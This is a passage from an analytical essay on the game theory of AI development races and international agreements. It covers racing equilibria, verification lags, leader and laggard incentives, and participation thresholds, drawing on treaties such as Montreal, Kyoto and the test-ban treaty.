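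A very dangerous technology thus makes both universal restraint and universal racing more stable. When r is 90%, nobody would want to be the only defector, since even a modest fear of catastrophe outweighs the gain. But if everyone else is racing, a developer that holds back achieves almost nothing and lowers its own payoff by 10. A developer could consistently believe that AI is extremely dangerous, want everyone to stop, and still race.

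*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) develops this pessimistic case for nations in a nearly winner-take-all race. Its model has a "suicide region", where nations deploy early despite a negative expected outcome because they prefer a slim chance of surviving as the first mover to certain doom as the follower. A higher shared risk enlarges this region, but that doesn't necessarily mean more racing overall, because the higher risk also turns the expected value of some deployments from positive to negative. The argument also assumes that if one nation waits, its rival will deploy. If the rival would wait too, the fear of becoming the follower is no reason to deploy early.

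### Whether one party's restraint changes what the others do

A developer can give several reasons for assuming that its rivals' plans are fixed. The rivals may have committed money to data centres years in advance, may be racing against somebody else, or may not notice that one company has slowed down. The more parties there are, the less likely any one of them is to sway the rest.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, object that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, comparing C(k) with D(k) at the same k is a mistake, since the party's own choice alters k. In the original example, with x at 0, a developer gets 0 when everyone defects. If its restraint brought in m others, it would get 5m − 10, so it would need enough influence to bring in at least three of the other four to come out ahead. A developer in an agreement that already includes everyone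 needs much less influence, because it only has to believe that its own defection would drive the others out, leaving it with 0 instead of 10.

Fudenberg and Koh's model shows how such influence might work between two firms. At each moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop, from a standstill to full speed. A safety threshold, representing the progress of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g, which is slower than full speed. A disaster becomes possible only once either firm's capability exceeds the threshold. A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a lower rate β with its rival's. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by keeping level with the threshold.

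Whether all-out racing or lasting restraint is an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard, a single measure of how dangerous racing is. Only racing is an equilibrium when the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), only restraint is when it is above (1 − g)α, and both are when it is in between. If α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half of full speed (g = 0.5), the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. Faster progress in safety research lowers both cut-offs, which makes restraint easier to sustain.

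In the middle range, a firm with a small lead should slow down if its rival will stop racing once it catches up. Against a rival that races whatever happens, slowing down only wastes the lead. Fudenberg and Koh work out one such case with a hazard of 0.9, where slowing down and then resuming the race gives the leader 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, and racing at once gives it 0.3448. Racing is therefore the best reply, though only by about 1.5%. A promise made beforehand may not settle what the rival will do after catching up.

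### Whether a later response can cancel the gain

Repeated games often support cooperation that a single round cannot, because a party that defects today can expect others to defect tomorrow. Dasdan argues that AI development does not meet the conditions this normally requires, which are patient players, endless repetition, and actions that everyone can observe perfectly.

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that the race may end once one party is so capable that the others can no longer compete, after which nobody can retaliate. The others might not see this coming, because research that reaches that point can look just like ordinary development or safety work until it does. *Why AGI is not like climate change* contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a country can absorb a first strike and still hit back. A party that loses the race to a controllable superintelligence might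 have no way to do so.

The objection is that most defections would not win the race immediately. Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm sees its rival's capability only after a fixed lag, when the rival releases its internal model to the public. A firm that races in secret gains ground during the lag and keeps it afterwards, even if the rival responds by racing too. If the hazard is low, restraint fails however short the lag is. In the middle range, the threat of a race deters both firms if the lag is short enough, and at high hazards restraint can survive any lag. More dangerous races can therefore tolerate slower monitoring. With the profit rates above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard above the threshold, their formula allows a lag about seven times as long when the hazard is 0.9 as when it is 0.6. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside a company could shorten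 the lag by reporting on models before release.

The threat works only on a firm that expects its rival to behave rationally. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines two firms that cannot resume once they stop. When trust in the rival's rationality is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria. Even good monitoring creates a new problem, because each firm would like to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped.

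Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, put the same issue in terms of two states or blocs that already have an agreement. The guarantees in the title are devices attached to AI chips that would let each side verify how the other uses them. If either side cheats and the other detects it, both abandon the agreement and race. Continued cooperation is worth 1 to each, winning is worth U(W), and losing or a catastrophe is worth 0. The agreement is stable if

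U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1

where P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and P(W | D) is the chance that the side that defects first wins it. Fast detection keeps the latter close to 50%, because the other side can respond before the cheat has built up much of a lead.

Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 for the value of winning, U(W), and 10% for the risk of catastrophe. Defecting is then worthwhile only if the first defector has more than a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the figure falls to about 56%, which even a fairly short head start might provide. Above a certain risk of catastrophe, defecting is not worthwhile however likely the defector is to win. Aarne and Petrie give this threshold as 1/U(W), but their inequality gives 1 − 1/U(W), which is a third when winning is worth 1.5.

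Valuing defeat and catastrophe equally makes the agreement look somewhat more stable than it is. As Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, a state would probably rather lose to other humans than see everyone destroyed. Losing would then be worth more than 0, which would make racing a more attractive gamble.

### How the number of teams and their information affect the risk

These models of response and retaliation have only two players. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also treats the race as a contest between two players, the United States and China. Two-player models cannot show how a party should respond when some of the others cooperate and the rest defect. *Humans Are More Diverse* extends its race to more than two companies, but the best-known model with any number of competitors is much older.

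*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster worth 0 to every team. If it works, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team is indifferent between a rival's success and a disaster.

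If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, giving up a little safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. The lost safety matters only if the team wins, which has a 1/n chance with n teams. More rivals therefore reduce the expected loss from cutting safety but not the gain. In equilibrium, each team chooses a safety level of µ/(en), or full safety if that is more than 1.

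The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 1, worked out from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In every column pair here, the risk rises with the number of teams and falls as enmity decreases. Extra teams reduce the risk in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for much more than safety shortcuts. Only weak teams then take chances, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors.

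Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information is often dangerous, whereas Fudenberg and Koh conclude that transparency helps, but they model different situations. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and cannot respond to each other, so a team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can use what they learn to punish a defector. An inspection that shows only whether a developer is keeping to a limit would provide some of the benefit of transparency with less of the danger, because it need not reveal how far ahead or behind the developer is.

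The teams also cannot stop, and a disaster is never worse for them than the worst defeat. Both assumptions favour recklessness. A team that thought extinction far worse than losing to a rival would choose more safety than the table shows.

Dasdan concludes more broadly that the incentive to defect grows with the number of parties, because each party benefits less from its own restraint. This is true of the public goods game, which divides the pot among all the players, but not generally of a shared danger. Adding developers to the five-party example leaves the temptation gap at 2 − x when all the others cooperate, because a developer's own chance of causing a catastrophe, and what it would lose in one, do not shrink when others join the field. However, each developer then has to rely on more others to cooperate.

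### How leaders and laggards can face different games

The five developers in the example are all alike, but a leader and a party trying to catch up may gain quite different amounts from defecting. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

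If the winner keeps control of its AI, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states get −C. The probability of losing control is zero if the winner paused and 15% if it raced. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on expert surveys, though no survey measured exactly that quantity. The chance of winning depends on the capability gap between the states, which of them raced, and a parameter σ for technological uncertainty.

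If the states are equally capable, W is 1 and σ is 0.1, racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. With W at 1, a safe defeat is worth 0, so C measures how large the drop from defeat to catastrophe is relative to the drop from victory to defeat. The table gives the values of C above which each state does better by pausing, first with no capability gap and then with a gap of 0.2. With that gap, the frontrunner would have an 88% chance of winning if both paused.

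| State | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either state, no gap | above 1.6 | above 8.9 |
| Frontrunner, gap of 0.2 | always | above 1.4 |
| Laggard, gap of 0.2 | above 3.6 | above 16.4 |

Two equal states have the same three ranges as the five developers. They both race when C is below 1.6, face an assurance game between 1.6 and 8.9, and both pause above that. With a gap of 0.2 and C at 2 or 3, pausing is dominant for the frontrunner, which would probably win anyway and has the most to lose from a disaster. Racing is dominant for the laggard, whose chance of winning rises from 12% to 38% if it races while the frontrunner pauses. Roussel and colleagues call this region Subversion. The other three regions are Preemption, where both race; Trust, the assurance game; and Safe Harmony, where both pause.

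A smaller prize lowers the threshold for a stable mutual pause. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, two equal states need a C of only 0.8, instead of 1.6. A higher σ also lowers the threshold, to about 0.8 when σ is 0.2. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one state always wins, even if both pause, so σ seems closer to a measure of how much luck decides the race. Their "pause" amounts to a slower and completely safe way of building the same technology, which is easier to accept than giving it up.

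In Aarne and Petrie's model, the leader is the reluctant party. At their suggested values, a state with an 80% chance of winning outside the agreement would do better to race, since racing would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 and joining would be worth 1. They nevertheless conclude that joining might be worthwhile for such a state, given plausible values. The leader would join only if the risk of catastrophe were above about 17%, or if the laggard offered concessions that made the agreement worth at least 8% more to the leader. Aarne and Petrie mention such concessions as a way to persuade a leader.

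The two models differ on who will hold out because they treat the lead differently. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the frontrunner keeps its 88% chance of winning if both sides pause, so it loses nothing and the laggard remains in second place. In Aarne and Petrie's model, the agreement gives both sides equal value, so the leader must give up a likely victory. A negotiator can expect resistance from the laggard if an agreement freezes the ranking and from the leader if it lets others catch up.

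In The New Indian Express, Aditya Sinha applies Roussel and colleagues' categories to Amodei's proposal that American developers slow down while export controls hold China back. He places the proposal in the Subversion region and objects that leaving that region requires the laggard to fear catastrophe more, not to have fewer chips. The formulas partly support him. If the gap widens from 0.2 to 0.5, the laggard needs a C of about 4.1, rather than 3.6, before it prefers to join a pause. But its chance of winning by racing against a paused frontrunner drops from 38% to 3%, and the risk of catastrophe from its racing drops from nearly 6% to under 0.5%. Export controls might therefore leave the laggard unwilling to pause but still make its defection much less dangerous, assuming they did widen the gap.

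### How beliefs about risk decide the game

Parties choose according to the payoffs they expect, which may differ from the real ones. If x is really 5 but all five developers believe it is 1, defection will look dominant to them, and they will end up with −25 each. Executives' beliefs about the risks make no difference only while the believed x stays below 2, so the Exame column is wrong to say that they make none at all.

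A high estimate of the total risk from AI need not mean a high x. Basu cites Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. Whether someone with that view should want their own company to hold back depends on how much doing so would reduce that risk. An executive who expects rivals to build the same systems a few months later may think that holding back would hardly reduce the risk, or would increase it because the rivals are less careful. Such an executive can sincerely warn of catastrophe and still see racing as the best reply.

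*Why AGI is not like climate change* points out that claims about the size of the prize can drive the race even if they are false, as long as the people deciding whether to build believe them. It also concedes that the dilemma would become a stag hunt if those people came to expect that a racer would lose control of the AI it built. The New Indian Express quotes President Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins", which in Roussel and colleagues' terms puts W at its maximum and leaves the least room for an agreement.

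Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control has been rising since 2023, citing expert statements, opinion polls, new safety institutes and an executive order by President Biden. Much of this evidence concerns people who do not make the decision, and Exame notes that Trump has revoked the order. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an account of their preprint by their own research group, Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, is more cautious and leaves open whether the conditions for a self-interested moratorium hold today.

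The spread of beliefs among the parties can matter as much as their average. Suppose three of the five developers put x at 5 and two sceptics put it at 1. The sceptics defect whatever the others do, so each of the other three can have at most two fellow cooperators, one short of its critical mass, and all five race. If the three had put x at 7, they would have cooperated even with the sceptics defecting.

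Now suppose that the five estimates are 11, 9, 7, 5 and 3, which gives critical masses of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The most worried developer cooperates whatever the others do. Its cooperation is enough for the second to join, those two are enough for the third, and so on until all five cooperate, so universal cooperation is the only equilibrium. If the most worried developer lowers its estimate from 11 to 9, it too will cooperate only if another developer does, and universal defection also becomes an equilibrium, even though the average estimate falls only from 7 to 6.6.

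## How participation thresholds change the decision to join

The five developers in the last example all cooperated because one of them was worried enough to start alone. Negotiators usually cannot count on having such a party, so they often write in a participation threshold, a condition that the membership must meet before the agreement binds anyone. According to *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), almost all international environmental treaties take effect only after a minimum number of countries have ratified them.

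### From signature to entry into force

*The Making of International Environmental Agreements* (2005) describes three stages. Governments first negotiate and sign a text that sets out the restraint and the participation threshold. National authorities then decide whether to ratify it. Once enough countries have ratified, the agreement enters into force and those countries are legally bound to keep the restraint. Until then, even countries that have ratified are not bound by it. Companies could do the same with a contract that takes effect only when a stated number of them have signed.

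Ratifying is therefore a conditional commitment, a promise to cooperate only if enough others do too. This makes it safer to ratify early. In the five-developer example, a developer that starts cooperating alone gets −10. If it instead ratifies an agreement with a threshold of four, it keeps getting 0 until three others have ratified.

The clause also changes what a party compares when it decides whether to join. Let the threshold be t. If fewer than t − 1 others have joined, the party's decision makes no difference yet, and it gets D(0) either way. If t or more others have joined, the agreement is in force without it, so it compares C(k) with D(k) as before. If exactly t − 1 others have joined, it is a pivotal party, meaning its decision determines whether the agreement is in force. It gets C(t − 1) by joining and D(0) by staying out. A pivotal party can't stay out and still benefit from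 the others' restraint, because they restrain themselves only if it joins.

Being pivotal gives a party no reason to join if it doesn't mind the agreement failing. *International Environment Conventions* points out that a country with nothing to lose from a breakdown has no incentive to take part.

Negotiators choose the threshold, whereas the payoffs determine the smallest viable coalition and critical mass, whether or not anyone has drafted an agreement. In the five-developer example without the catastrophe term, the smallest viable coalition is four, and there is no critical mass because defection is always the better reply. If negotiators set the threshold below the smallest viable coalition, the pivotal party gains nothing by joining and may lose.

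### Thresholds of five, four and three

Suppose members comply once the agreement is in force and everyone defects if it is not. Each cell gives a developer's payoff from joining, then from staying out.

| Others that have joined | Threshold of five | Threshold of four | Threshold of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10, 0 | 10, 12 | 10, 12 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 5, 0 | 5, 9 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
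| 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

With a threshold of five, joining is weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than staying out and is better in at least one case, so a developer doesn't need to predict what the others will do. If all five join, each gets 10 and the total is 50. Nobody joining is also a Nash equilibrium, since one signature changes nothing when the other four are missing, but no developer has a reason to prefer it.

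With a threshold of four, exactly four developers join. Each gets 5 and would get 0 by leaving. The fifth stays out because it gets 12 by staying out and would get 10 by joining. The five payoffs total 32. The model in *The Making of International Environmental Agreements* gives the same result for any number of countries. If an agreement enters into force, its membership equals the threshold, because any surplus member would gain by withdrawing. Without a threshold, no agreement is stable in that model.

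Each of the five developers would prefer to be the one that stays out. If they decide one at a time, a developer that can convince the rest it will never join gets the 12. If they decide simultaneously and have no way to agree on who stays out, there is an equilibrium in which each joins with probability 10/11. All five then join 62% of the time, exactly four join 31%, and the agreement fails the other 7%. The expected total is about 41, so not knowing who will free-ride helps the group.

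With a threshold of three, the pivotal developer gets 0 whether it joins or not. If three join anyway, the two outsiders get the entire total of 18. With a threshold of two, the pivotal developer would get −5 by joining, so it would refuse.

The parties also have to agree on the threshold. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, add this decision to the game and find that countries settle on a threshold that sustains a partial coalition. In the five-developer example, a developer equally likely to end up in any position expects 6.4 from a threshold of four and 10 from a threshold of five, so it would vote for five. A developer confident of being the outsider would vote for four.

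Thresholds work differently in an assurance game. With the catastrophe term x set to 5, the critical mass is three, and everyone gets −25 if all defect. If the threshold is also three, the pivotal developer gets −10 by joining instead of −25. Once three have joined, the other two also do better by joining than by defecting, so all five join even though the threshold requires only three.

### Full membership and the risk of a refusal

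A threshold of five produces the highest total payoff but lets any one developer block the agreement. A developer might refuse to join regardless of what the others do, perhaps because its board doubts the danger or its government objects. Suppose each of the five developers has an independent chance of refusing. Suppose also that with a threshold of four, exactly four join whenever at least four are willing. The table shows the chance that the agreement enters into force and the expected total payoff.

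| Chance that each refuses | Threshold of five: in force | Expected total | Threshold of four: in force | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50 | 100% | 32 |
| 5% | 77% | 38.7 | 98% | 31.3 |
| 10% | 59% | 29.5 | 92% | 29.4 |
| 20% | 33% | 16.4 | 74% | 23.6 |
| 30% | 17% | 8.4 | 53% | 16.9 |

The two thresholds are about equally good when the chance of refusal is 10%, and above that the lower one is better. Above about 35%, a threshold of three would have a higher expected total than either, but only because of what the outsiders gain.

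Unanimity also becomes harder to reach as the number of parties grows. If each party independently has a 10% chance of refusing, all of them agree 59% of the time with five parties, 35% with ten and 12% with twenty. A threshold of 80% is met 92%, 93% and 96% of the time in the same groups, because the share that refuses varies less in a large group. This may be related to Black, Levi and de Meza's (1993) finding that having many countries can improve a treaty's prospects. They also found that the best ratification level changes fairly little with circumstances, which is encouraging for negotiators who know the payoffs only roughly.

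Refusals are unlikely to be independent in AI, because several of the leading developers answer to the same government. In the extreme case, a single cause makes all five refuse 10% of the time, and otherwise none refuses. The expected total is then 45 with a threshold of five and 28.8 with a threshold of four. The lower threshold protects against a single holdout, so it doesn't help when developers refuse as a group.

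### Why voluntary agreements tend to stay small

No authority can force a sovereign state to join a treaty or stay in it, so the treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied such treaties with two models, including a repeated game in which countries can renegotiate. In both models, when many countries share a resource, a treaty can improve little on the outcome without cooperation.

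Later work mostly supported him. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews this literature and reports that stable agreements typically have two or three members. In a common version of the model, they never have more than four, however many countries there are.

A paper published by FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, sets out one of Barrett's examples, in which ten identical countries decide how much pollution to cut. Each unit cut by any country is worth 10 to every country, and cutting q units costs a country q²/8. A country acting alone cuts 40 units, because at that point one more would cost it as much as the 10 it gains. Members of an agreement count the benefits to all members, so each cuts 120 units in a group of three and 400 in a group of ten.

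| Members | Cut by each member | Payoff of each member | Payoff of each outsider | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

A third country gets 4,600 whether it joins the first two or not, and the example assumes that it joins. Joining would reduce a fourth country's payoff from 6,200 to 5,600, so it stays out. The stable agreement has three members and achieves only 12% of the possible gain.

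The group of three holds together because the other two relax their efforts if one leaves. A country that leaves saves 1,600 in costs but also loses 1,600 in benefits, half because it cuts less itself and half because the other two do. A country that leaves a group of ten saves 19,800 in costs and loses only 7,200 in benefits. The remaining nine still have good reason to cut a great deal, so they reduce their cuts by far too little to deter it from leaving.

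Stable coalitions tend to be small when the gains from cooperation are large. Barrett (2000) explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that deterring free riders in such cases takes stiff penalties, which often aren't credible because they hurt the countries that impose them. In one version of the model described by FAO, many countries sign, but when the total number of countries is large, this happens only if full cooperation would achieve little more than no cooperation. However, the number of countries in a stable coalition in Barrett's models ranges from none to all, depending on the cost and benefit functions.

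The five developers are in an even worse position than the ten countries because their limit is all or nothing. If one developer leaves, the others don't loosen the limit in response, so no reaction deters it from leaving. Without a threshold, even an agreement between two developers breaks up. A threshold replaces the mild reaction in Barrett's example with a severe one, because when a pivotal member leaves, all the others stop restraining themselves.

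### Broader and shallower agreements

An agreement can also attract more members by asking less of each one. In Finus (2004), *Modesty Pays*, members aim for smaller cuts than would be best for them as a group. This makes free-riding less attractive, so more members join, and the total cut can be larger even though each member does less.

Applying his approach to Barrett's ten countries shows roughly how large the gain could be. In the table, the level of ambition is the fraction of their combined benefit that members count when choosing their cuts.

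| Ambition | Stable number of members | Cut by each member | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 120 | 57,200 |
| 50% | 6 | 120 | 76,400 |
| 35% | 10 | 140 | 115,500 |

At 35%, all ten countries join and the total payoff is twice what the ambitious agreement achieves. The total is still well below 200,000, which is consistent with Finus's conclusion that a modest treaty can improve on an ambitious one but cannot produce the best outcome.

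Barrett makes a similar case for "broad but shallow" treaties, especially where the total cost of providing the good falls as more countries share the work. He also warns that full membership doesn't prove a treaty has succeeded, because countries can still free-ride after they have all signed, with every country doing too little.

For the five developers, a weaker limit is no easier to sustain if the benefit, cost and exposure loss all shrink by the same proportion, because defection remains the dominant choice. A weaker limit is easier to sustain when its cost falls faster than its benefit. Suppose a limit half as strict brings half the safety benefit and half the exposure loss, but costs a quarter as much to keep. If all five cooperate, each gets 6.25. A developer that defects while the other four cooperate gets 6, so nobody gains by leaving, even without a threshold. However, each developer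 gets 6.25 instead of the 10 it would get if all five kept the full limit.

Whether costs follow this pattern depends on the restraint. A two-week waiting period might cost much less than a quarter of what an eight-week one would, because customers hardly notice a short delay. Data centre inspections may be the opposite, since much of the expense comes with the first visit.

In *The Making of International Environmental Agreements*, no participation threshold works if an agreement requires restraint above a certain level, because even with the best number of members, each would be better off with no agreement. Below that level, several thresholds may work. The highest of these reduces pollution most but leaves members hardly better off than if they had never signed, so governments that negotiate for their own countries may prefer a lower one.

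### Whether the others would really walk away

A threshold works only if parties believe that the agreement will fail without them. In the vast majority of cases, the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, doubts that they would believe this, because countries left with too few partners would usually still want to act. It also notes that treaties usually end up with more members than their thresholds require, so most members were never pivotal.

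In the five-developer example, suppose the threshold is five and one developer refuses. The other four could sign a new agreement with a threshold of four and get 5 each instead of 0. A developer that anticipates this will refuse, expecting to get 12 instead of 10. As with Pettit's foul dealers, the others' threat to abandon cooperation is believable only if a holdout does so much damage that they would gain nothing by cooperating without it.

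A threshold of four is more credible because, if only three developers are willing, a new agreement among them would give them 0 each, no more than they would get without one. In general, the threat to walk away is believable when the threshold is set at the smallest viable coalition, and becomes less believable as the threshold rises above that. If negotiators demand unanimity, the other parties may expect them to settle for a lower threshold.

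Economists disagree about how the remaining members would respond to a departure. According to Grabisch and colleagues, models that predict small coalitions assume that the other members stay together if one country leaves, while models that support an agreement of all countries assume that the agreement collapses completely. In a third approach, each country works out who else would leave or join after it does. Setting the threshold at n is an attempt to make the assumption of complete collapse true by writing it into the treaty.

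Entry-into-force clauses usually cover only the start of an agreement. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not end merely because its membership drops below the number it needed to enter into force, unless its text provides otherwise. A developer that joins under a threshold of five could therefore leave the following year and get 12 while the other four remain bound. To keep every member pivotal, an agreement has to lapse whenever membership falls below the threshold, but this also lets any member end it at any time. A charge for leaving is less drastic, and in an example by Grabisch and colleagues, an exit cost led to a larger stable coalition.

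Empty threats are one explanation for the IPCC's observation about membership, and an assurance game is another. In such a game, membership should exceed the threshold, as it did when x was 5. The threshold clause protects early members but has little influence on later ones, who join because enough others have.

### What a pivotal party can demand

A party that can block an agreement can also ask to be paid not to block it. With a threshold of five, the fifth signature is worth 10 to each of the other four developers, so they would give up anything less than 40 in total to get it. With a threshold of four, the fourth signature is worth 5 to each of the other three signatories, or 15 in total.

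Each developer would therefore like to sign last, and if all wait for the others, the agreement does not take effect. A lower threshold reduces the problem, because a willing developer outside the agreement can take the place of one that asks for too much.

### Counting parties and weighting them

Parties vary widely in size, so a treaty can require that its members account for a certain share of the harmful activity. A party then has a veto if its own share is larger than the share that may stay out. Three well-known treaties handled this differently.

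The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Under Article 16, it could enter into force only after at least eleven ratifications, from parties that together accounted for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption of those chemicals in 1986. Without the consumption requirement, eleven small countries could have brought the treaty into force with almost no effect on the ozone layer. The Protocol entered into force on 1 January 1989, the earliest date its text allowed, and every member state of the United Nations has since joined. The threshold is only part of the reason, since the treaty also restricted trade with countries that had not joined.

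The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited greenhouse gas emissions. To take effect, it needed 55 ratifications under Article 25, including ratifications by industrialised countries that together accounted for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Barrett notes that by January 2000 the treaty had 84 signatories but only 22 parties. The requirement for 55 ratifications was the easier condition to meet because developing countries counted towards it, although the treaty set no limits on their emissions.

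The emissions condition was harder to meet. Countries with up to 45% of the emissions could stay out, so at first no single country could block the treaty, not even the United States with 36%. But when the United States rejected the treaty in 2001, it left only 9 points of that margin, and the treaty could no longer take effect without Russia, which had 17%. Later that year negotiators nearly doubled the credit that Russia could claim for its forests. Russia ratified in 2004, a few months after the European Union had agreed to terms for its entry into the World Trade Organization. It is uncertain how much these concessions mattered, because Russia had another reason to ratify. Its limit was well above its actual emissions, and it could hope to sell the difference.

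The Protocol met its participation threshold and entered into force in February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption, but it was weak. Canada later withdrew. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, judged the emission limits too generous and argued that a successor would have to enforce both participation and compliance.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996. Under Article XIV, it cannot enter into force until 44 listed states, which had nuclear reactors and took part in the negotiations, have all ratified it. This makes sense if one state that kept testing would spoil the ban for everyone, but it gives every listed state a veto. Even if each had only a 2% chance of refusing, all 44 would ratify just 41% of the time. Some refusals were in fact close to certain, since the list included India, which had already announced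 that it would not sign. More than 170 states have ratified the treaty, but it has never entered into force because several listed states, including the United States and China, have not. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The treaty's failure to enter into force didn't lead to a return to regular testing. In its first 25 years, only India, Pakistan and North Korea carried out declared nuclear tests. States can observe a restraint without being legally bound, as the definition of k allows. But the treaty's on-site inspections cannot begin until it is in force, so until then a state that suspects another of testing cannot use them.

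A simple count of ratifying states would be a poor threshold for an AI treaty, because most states build no frontier AI. Weighting states by their computing power would be closer to the Montreal approach. That approach suits harms that add up, such as ozone depletion, because members that account for two-thirds of consumption control about two-thirds of the problem. It suits AI less well if a single unrestrained developer is likely to cause a catastrophe, because leaving even a small share of computing power outside the agreement is then too dangerous. People who expect that have a reason to name the indispensable parties, as the test-ban treaty did, and to accept the risk that one of them never ratifies.

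Choosing a base year is also awkward. Montreal and Kyoto used figures from before they were signed, which stopped countries from arguing over every new estimate. But shares of frontier computing power may change so fast that a fixed base year would soon leave out some of the most important developers.

### Which members bring in the rest

Negotiators rarely sign up everyone at once, and some members do more than others to attract the rest. Heal and Kunreuther (2010) study games in which each party that joins makes joining more attractive to the others, and both full participation and no participation are equilibria. They call a group a tipping set if its joining makes it worthwhile for all the others to join. If a given party affects all the others equally, the smallest tipping set consists of the parties whose joining most increases the others' gain from joining.

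The developer whose cooperation does the most good may not be the one that gives others the most reason to join. In the five-developer example, a developer that cooperates makes every other developer safer by 3, but the others get this benefit whether or not they cooperate, so it doesn't encourage them to join. They have more reason to join because the developer stops taking 2 from each cooperator. A recruiter should therefore look for the developer whose competition the others fear most, which may not be the one with the most dangerous models.

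With x at 5, three developers form a tipping set, since three is the critical mass. If one of the five is such a strong competitor that its restraint reduces the others' temptation gap by 4 rather than 2, that developer and any one other are enough to bring in the remaining three. Two ordinary developers are still not enough. Without the catastrophe term, there is no tipping set, because a developer does better by defecting even when all the others have joined.

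The party whose joining would bring in the most others may also be the most reluctant to join. In another of Heal and Kunreuther's examples, ten parties each get a payoff from joining equal to the number of others that have joined. Staying out is worth 0.91 to party 1, 1.82 to party 2, and so on up to 9.1 for party 10. Only party 10 can bring in everyone by joining first. If it does, party 1 gets 1 by joining and 0.91 by staying out, so it joins too. Party 2 then joins because two others have, and the rest follow in order until all ten are in. If party 5 starts instead, parties 1 to 4 follow, but party 6 would get 5 by joining and 5.46 by staying out, so it and the remaining parties stay out.

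Party 10 is also the one that would rather stay out, because it gets 9 inside the agreement and 9.1 outside. Heal and Kunreuther describe everyone joining as an equilibrium of this example, but party 10 would leave unless it were bound or compensated. A payment slightly above 0.1 would keep party 10 in, and the other nine would stay too. Spending the same money on party 1, the keenest to join, would achieve nothing, because party 2 would still not follow.

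Some evidence suggests that real treaties spread this way. Heal and Kunreuther's *Social Reinforcement* (2007), an earlier version of the paper, cites Wagner's study of when countries ratified the Montreal Protocol, which found that each ratification made others more likely. *Social Reinforcement* also describes how unleaded petrol spread. The United States introduced it first and paid much of the cost of redesigning engines and refineries, which made it cheaper for other countries to follow. Germany switched before Italy, and because many Germans drove to Italy on holiday, filling stations in parts of Italy sold unleaded petrol before the law required it.

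Early members of an AI agreement could lower the cost of joining for later ones by developing tests and secure inspection methods that others can use. This would help developers that are already inclined to join, but it is less likely to persuade one that stays out because it expects to take the members' customers.

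## What experiments and simulations show about thresholds

Participation thresholds work only if parties respond to them as the theory assumes. Treaties are poor evidence of whether they do, because no two have the same members and nobody can rerun a negotiation with a different threshold. Experimenters can change one condition at a time in a laboratory, where the subjects, mostly students, play for small sums of real money.

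### Reaching a known target

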